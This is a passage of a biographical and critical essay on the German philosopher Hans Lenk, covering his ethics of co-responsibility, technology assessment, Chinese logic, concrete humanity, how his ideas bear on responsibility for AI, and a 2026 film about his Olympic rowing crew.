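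The rules can conflict. The list as a whole doesn't rank them from 1 to 20, and it can't be applied like a formula. Rule 8 favours the people directly affected, while rule 17 gives very high priority to people who don't exist yet. Rule 15 places concrete humanity above universal principles, although rules 1 and 6 look much like universal principles. If a town were deciding whether to close a polluting factory that employs most of its residents, rule 13 would favour closing it, and rule 14 might favour keeping it open, depending on whether the jobs count as an economic use or a human need. Lenk called the rules guidelines and wanted experts and the public to test them. They work best when a narrow interest conflicts with a basic right, but most people would reach the same verdict in those cases without them.

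### Sharing responsibility

Few modern technologies have a single author, and scientists and philosophers disagreed about what this means for responsibility. The physicist Rudolf Mößbauer said in 1994 that basic research carries no responsibility. The biochemist Ernst Chain went further and exempted even weapons researchers, arguing that politicians decide how to use their work. But Karl Popper argued that special knowledge and power bring special responsibility. The philosopher Hermann Lübbe replied that nobody can be responsible for consequences beyond his power to act.

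Lenk thought most of these arguments assumed a sole culprit. If the only choice is between blaming one scientist for everything and blaming him for nothing, Lübbe's position looks reasonable. Lenk proposed co-responsibility, a share of the responsibility for a result that many people produced. Each person's share depends on how much they took part, how much they knew and how much they could influence the result. Co-responsibility also covers future harm, so a researcher who can foresee damage has a duty to help prevent it. In fields such as genetic engineering, discovery and application are now too close for "basic research" to serve as an excuse.

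One objection to shared responsibility is that nobody feels it. Lenk accepted that the more people belong to a group, the less responsible each tends to feel, and he cited research on "risky shift", the tendency of groups to take more dangerous decisions than their members would take alone. But he denied that feeling less responsible makes people less responsible. In 1991 he and Maring published the article "A Pie-Model of Moral Responsibility?", and in 2020 he argued that only compensation for damage can be divided like a pie. A member of parliament who votes for a bad law, for example, doesn't bear just one six-hundredth of the responsibility because 599 others were in the chamber. Lenk added that a group's responsibility must never shield its members, as when concentration camp guards claimed to have been mere cogs, and that blaming individuals doesn't clear the organisation.

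Lenk's claim that responsibility doesn't diminish when people share it is convincing when any one of them could have prevented the harm. If three engineers know that a valve is faulty and each could have stopped the plant, each is responsible for the whole explosion, not a third of it. The claim is harder to apply when nobody could have prevented the harm alone. Lenk's example was overgrazing in the Sahel, where a herder who withdraws his animals may just leave more grass for his neighbours' animals. He conceded that appeals to conscience are too weak in such cases and recommended incentives, with as few commands and prohibitions as possible. He also said that each person's share of responsibility depends on his influence. The two claims are compatible if everyone is answerable but some have to do more about the harm, but Lenk offered no method for working out how much more.

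### Oaths, commissions and institutions

Popper had suggested that science students make a promise modelled on the Hippocratic oath, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed a wording in 1999. Lenk liked the idea but expected little from it, because almost anyone could swear such a general oath, nobody can enforce it, and scientific careers reward people for ignoring it. He cited a study by the sociologist Bernard Barber (1976), who found that ambitious but less successful American medical researchers were more inclined to set ethical scruples aside in experiments on people.

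He was equally doubtful about a standing ethics commission for all of science. He thought ethics committees make sense for experiments on people because their members can examine a specific plan and a fairly well-known risk. A commission for all research would have to predict discoveries, and the "super-experts" it needs don't exist. Lenk regarded these as political questions.

He preferred to train young scientists on real cases, and he wanted hearings, awards for people who act responsibly, and procedures for judging misconduct. His objection to the oath also applies to training alone, since an ethics course doesn't change what advances a scientist's career. The procedures are the stronger part of his proposal. He was impatient with vague official efforts. When the German Research Foundation and the Leopoldina academy issued recommendations on security-relevant research in 2014, he complained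 that they wrote "can" where they meant "should", didn't distinguish kinds of responsibility and gave no rules for conflicts between them.

Ropohl put more weight on institutions than Lenk did. In *Ethik und Technikbewertung* ("Ethics and technology assessment", 1996) he argued that appeals to the individual engineer ask too much of an employee who works on one part of a product and can't decide whether the firm will sell it. He concluded that society has to organise the assessment of technology. They differed mainly in emphasis. Lenk had called for an "ethics of institutions" as early as 1987, but he still regarded personal moral responsibility as the model for every other kind.

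### The engineers' guideline

Both men helped bring technology assessment, the organised study of a technology's likely effects, into the engineering profession. Under VDI 3780, a guideline of the Association of German Engineers, engineers should examine the state of a technology and its possible development, estimate the direct and indirect consequences of the technology and its alternatives, judge these consequences by explicit goals and values, and work out options for action. The guideline lists eight values: functioning, economic efficiency, prosperity, safety, health, environmental quality, personal development and the quality of society.

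Some of these values support one another, as efficiency supports prosperity, while others compete. For example, a second braking system makes a lift safer but more expensive. Under the guideline, engineers should make such conflicts visible. It doesn't rank the values, whereas Lenk's eleventh rule puts safety first.

The VDI issued the finished guideline in March 1991. Grunwald dates it to 1989, which probably refers to a draft. The bibliography by Mieg and colleagues lists it under 1991, with Lenk as a co-author. He also wrote about the value foundations of technology assessment with Ropohl and the philosopher Friedrich Rapp in 1988. A committee wrote the guideline, however, so it can't be taken as a statement of Lenk's own ethics.

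### Computers

In two articles listed by Mieg and colleagues, Lenk asked whether information systems can be morally responsible. The first was a three-page piece in the magazine *Wechselwirkung* in 1988, and the second was a longer one in the computing journal *Informatik-Spektrum* in 1989. In 2020 he named persons and corporations as the possible bearers of responsibility and did not mention machines. He was more troubled by the internet, where he could not see who could be held responsible for the information in circulation. He called an ethics of information an urgent task but did not yet see how to make one work in practice.

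## International offices, late work and reception, 1991–2026

Lenk was president of the German Philosophical Society, the national association of academic philosophers, from 1991 to 1993. The theme of its 1993 congress in Berlin was "New realities", and Lenk edited the proceedings with Hans Poser of the Technical University of Berlin.

The International Federation of Philosophical Societies is made up of national and specialist societies and holds the World Congress of Philosophy every five years. Lenk sat on its steering committee from 1994 to 2008 and was vice president from the Boston congress of 1998 to the Istanbul congress of 2003. The International Institute of Philosophy in Paris, founded in 1937, is much smaller. Its members are individual philosophers, who elect new members and meet to discuss a set theme. Lenk joined in 1994, was president from 2005 to 2008 and then became honorary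 president. Ö1's *Hans Lenk, Philosoph und Olympiasieger im Rudern* (2026), the programme note for an Austrian radio portrait, calls the institute the world academy of philosophers. The nickname reflects the institute's prestige, but the institute has no authority over the profession.

Lenk was also the founding president of societies that linked German philosophers with colleagues in Argentina, Chile, Hungary and Romania, and of a German-Russian society for the philosophy of science and technology. Russian readers could already read the Karlsruhe work in a 1989 Moscow anthology of West German philosophy of technology. One of its editors, Vitaly Gorokhov, later wrote with Lenk about nanotechnology. The Russian Academy of Sciences made Lenk a member in 2003.

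Lenk received nine honorary doctorates according to a profile by the International Academy for the Philosophy of the Sciences (AIPS), to which he belonged, or ten according to the author's note in LeseHits' *Lenk, Hans*. Eight are easy to identify: one from Cologne, two from Córdoba in Argentina, two from Hungary and three from Russia. Seven of these came from countries with which he had founded a society, so they probably recognised his work as an organiser as well as his philosophy.

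The number of his books is just as uncertain. Ö1 puts it at about 150, the AIPS at 165 and LeseHits at 170. The two higher figures include books he edited, so they don't show how many he wrote himself.

### Kant and Chinese logic

In 2004, two hundred years after Kant's death, the Paris institute met in Karlsruhe and Heidelberg to discuss him. Lenk and Wiehl published the results in the 488-page *Kant Today* (2006). The publisher describes Kant as an up-to-date thinker, even more so in moral and political philosophy than in the theory of knowledge. It mentions his universal moral principles, his insistence on law and his hope of avoiding war between peoples.

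Lenk's theory of knowledge owed much to Kant. He had subtitled *Interpretationskonstrukte* a "critique of interpretive reason", after the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Kant held that people experience the world through forms that the mind supplies, and that these forms are the same for everyone. Lenk agreed that people can grasp the world only through such forms, but he thought people could change many of them. This raises a difficulty that Kant didn't face, because if the forms vary, people from different cultures might reason by different rules, and an international meeting of philosophers could settle nothing by argument.

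Lenk studied classical Chinese philosophy with Gregor Paul, a Karlsruhe philosopher who specialised in East Asian thought. The American scholar Chad Hansen had argued that early Chinese thinkers asked whether people used names properly, rather than whether sentences were true. Lenk and Paul included essays by Hansen and by scholars who disagreed with him in *Epistemological Issues in Classical Chinese Philosophy* (1993).

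Paul's own chapter argued that the later Mohists, a school active around 300 BC, accepted logical principles equivalent to Aristotle's. In one of their examples, one person calls an animal an ox and another says it isn't. The Mohists concluded that the two can't both be right, which is the law of non-contradiction, expressed in a language that has little in common with Greek.

The passage is very good evidence that Chinese thinkers knew the law. It is weaker evidence that all logic is universal, because the Mohists were a single school and later Chinese philosophers largely neglected them. A better argument for universality is that someone who accepted every statement along with its denial couldn't disagree with anybody, or even tell a traveller which road to take. But this argument supports only a minimal logic, and doesn't settle, for example, the intuitionists' dispute over "p or not p".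 Lenk and Paul returned to the subject in *Transkulturelle Logik* ("Transcultural logic", 2014), subtitled "Universality in diversity".

### Concrete humanity

The fifteenth of Lenk's priority rules puts "concrete humanity" before abstract demands. He developed the idea in *Konkrete Humanität* (1998) and traced it to Albert Schweitzer (1875–1965), the Alsatian theologian and organist who became a doctor and founded a hospital at Lambaréné, in what is now Gabon. Lenk published a book on Schweitzer's ethics in 2000, and the subtitle of his 2013 memoir includes the phrase "from Lake Albano to Lambaréné". RelBib's library catalogue entry *Lenk, Hans 1935-2024* lists a late essay about a "posthumous visit" to Schweitzer.

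Schweitzer began with the experience of a person who wants to live and notices that the living things around him want to live too. He concluded that people should have reverence for life, which means helping living things and harming them only when necessary. He called abstraction the death of ethics because he thought of ethics as a relationship with particular living beings. He also wrote that humanity consists in never sacrificing a human being to a purpose.

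Suppose a hospital closes to visitors at eight, and a man arrives at nine to see his dying wife. The rule exists so that patients can rest. A nurse who turns him away obeys the rule but harms one of the patients it is meant to protect. Concrete humanity requires her to consider the particular people involved and let him in.

In *Das flexible Vielfachwesen*, Lenk (2009) traced the idea back to ancient China and presented Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BC, as the first ethicist of concrete humanity. Mencius taught that anyone who suddenly sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm, without first thinking of a reward. When asked whether a man may give his drowning sister-in-law his hand, although propriety forbade men and women to touch, he answered that only a wolf would let her drown.

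These cases are convincing partly because the kindness harms nobody else. An official who moves a desperate applicant to the top of a waiting list makes other people wait longer, and they may be just as desperate. Concrete humanity leads him to put the person he can see first, which is sometimes just favouritism. Schweitzer thought such conflicts had no clean solution and refused to rank living things in advance. Lenk did draw up a ranking, but a rule of putting humanity before principles can't help people recognise when a principle protects someone they have overlooked.

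### A creature of many capacities

*Das flexible Vielfachwesen* (roughly "The flexible multiple being") is an introduction to philosophical anthropology, the study of what human beings are. The most famous German thinkers in this field each emphasised one human feature. Max Scheler described human beings as spirits open to the world, while Helmuth Plessner described them as creatures who can look at themselves from outside. Arnold Gehlen thought that nature had equipped them so badly that they needed culture to survive. Ernst Cassirer called them animals that use symbols.

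Lenk discussed all four and added many other features. He described early humans as making tools, hunting in groups, carrying bags and inventing culture, and later chapters deal with rights, gender, religion, play and virtual reality. He thought that human nature, like technology, had no single essence.

In one chapter, Lenk extended *Eigenleistung*, his idea of freely chosen achievement, beyond sport to include artistic and creative work. He called the human being *Homo performator*, a creature that acts and achieves for itself.

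A long list of capacities describes people better than any one of them, but it does less to distinguish them from other animals. Chimpanzees also use tools, and wolves hunt in groups. In a 1995 article, "Das metainterpretierende Wesen" ("The meta-interpreting being"), Lenk had singled out the human ability to interpret one's own interpretations, which corresponds to the sixth level of his theory of knowledge. This ability is a much better candidate for something only humans have, though it is the kind of single defining trait that his longer list was meant to replace.

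The word "flexible" in Lenk's title is also awkward, because employers would welcome the idea that the flexibility they demand is simply human nature. The American sociologist Richard Sennett argued in 1998 that modern firms damage their workers' character by demanding flexibility. Lenk devoted a section to whether "flexible capitalism" had shaped a new kind of human being.

### Responsibility for artificial intelligence

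Grunwald heads the institute for technology assessment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, the successor to Lenk's university. In his 2024 tribute he wrote that Lenk's analysis of responsibility had set a precedent in debates about new technologies such as synthetic biology and artificial intelligence. He was honouring a colleague and gave no examples, so the claim needs other support.

In 2020, philosophers writing about automation cited Lenk to explain why calling someone responsible for a killing means more than naming a cause. The sun may be "responsible" for melting a candle, but people don't expect it to explain why it did so. Lenk's theory of action has also reached media ethics. In *Verantwortung*, Debatin names Lenk's 1978 essay among the works he mainly follows.

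Shared vocabulary is poor evidence of influence, however, because Lenk didn't invent all his terms. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart was already writing about role responsibility in the 1960s. Universität Graz's notice *Kropf, Spöck und Werner* (2026) announces an article on the role responsibility of care robots, but its authors could have taken the term from elsewhere. They argue that such robots are suitable targets of "thin blame", even though they aren't moral agents. Lenk had said only that persons and corporations could bear responsibility.

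Other recent work doesn't cite Lenk. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) builds instead on the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel and the American political theorist Iris Marion Young. She objects that philosophers often equate responsibility with attribution or liability. In her view, people also have duties for the future and owe reasons to everyone their actions affect.

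This is less of an objection to Lenk than it sounds. He held that responsibility is always ascribed, but he used the word more broadly, and his six places can include future tasks and the people to whom someone owes something. He and Buddeberg disagree about what comes first. Lenk started from ascription, while Buddeberg follows Apel in holding that everyone already shares a responsibility before anyone assigns particular tasks. Everyone must help to discover problems, discuss them publicly, make sure that somebody deals with them, and examine the norms themselves.

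Buddeberg's approach suits artificial intelligence in one respect, because legislators are still writing many of the rules. But a duty that falls on everyone is easy to neglect, and she admits that many people probably follow their own interests. Lenk's concept of co-responsibility is more useful after something has gone wrong, since it includes criteria for judging each person's share of the responsibility.

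A hospital might require a doctor to approve every diagnosis that an AI system proposes. Buddeberg points out that such a supervisor can do the job only if she understands the proposals, can weigh the moral and legal issues and has enough time. The managers might give her only two minutes for each patient, and the system might offer no reasons. If she then approves a wrong diagnosis, her signature makes her look solely responsible. By Lenk's criteria, much of the responsibility belongs to the managers, who knew about the time limit and could have changed it, and some may belong to the developers. The doctor keeps a share too, especially if she could have refused to work that way.

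Buddeberg likewise thinks that people share responsibility to different degrees, depending on their power to act, though she reached this view from a different starting point.

### Last years, a film and a radio portrait

In 2022 KIT gave Lenk a lifetime achievement award. Grunwald, who last saw him there, remembered his witty acceptance speech and described him as a gifted comic observer of his profession. Lenk died in July 2024, aged 89.

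Two years later, Lenk was a character in the feature film *Adams Acht*, which opened in German cinemas on 17 September 2026. It follows Karl Adam and his crew to the gold medal in Rome. Hannu Salonen directed it, Oliver Masucci plays Adam, and Felix Kammerer plays Lenk. Buckhorn reported that the filmmakers shot it in and around Ratzeburg and in Slovakia. Only one of the real gold medallists, Klaus Bittner, was still alive in May 2026.

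The main events are well documented, from the German failure in 1956 to the victory in Rome. But Rhein-Zeitung's *«Adams Acht»- Ruderdrama mit Oliver Masucci* (2026) introduces the story as an underdog's victory over the favourite. This is only partly right, because although the Americans had the great Olympic record, the Germans were the reigning European champions.

The film gives Lenk a lover, Ulla, who lives across the lake in East Germany. The setting is realistic, because part of the north-eastern shore belonged to East Germany, which had sealed the border in 1952. But the film is not evidence that the romance happened, or of anything else about Lenk's private life. The same caution applies to the sabotage attempts in the distributor's synopsis and to Adam's adversary, whom Heino Ferch plays, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Heino Ferch* (2026).

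Adam's past under National Socialism is more serious. The synopsis refers to his involvement, and the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Rudern mit den Rechten* (2026) describes him as a heroic teacher with a Nazi past. His 1937 student boxing title shows only that he competed under the regime. Historians, not a screenplay, would have to establish what else he did.

Ö1 broadcast a portrait of Lenk on 4 October 2026, recalling a visit to him in 2023, when he was 88. The programme note describes him, as he appears in the film, as a prospective philosophy student, but by 1960 he had been studying philosophy for five years and was a year away from his doctorate. The note also credits Adam with inspiring his interest in mathematics, logic, physics and philosophy. Lenk had chosen mathematics and philosophy in Freiburg before he moved north and joined the Ratzeburg club, though Adam may well have encouraged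 his interest.
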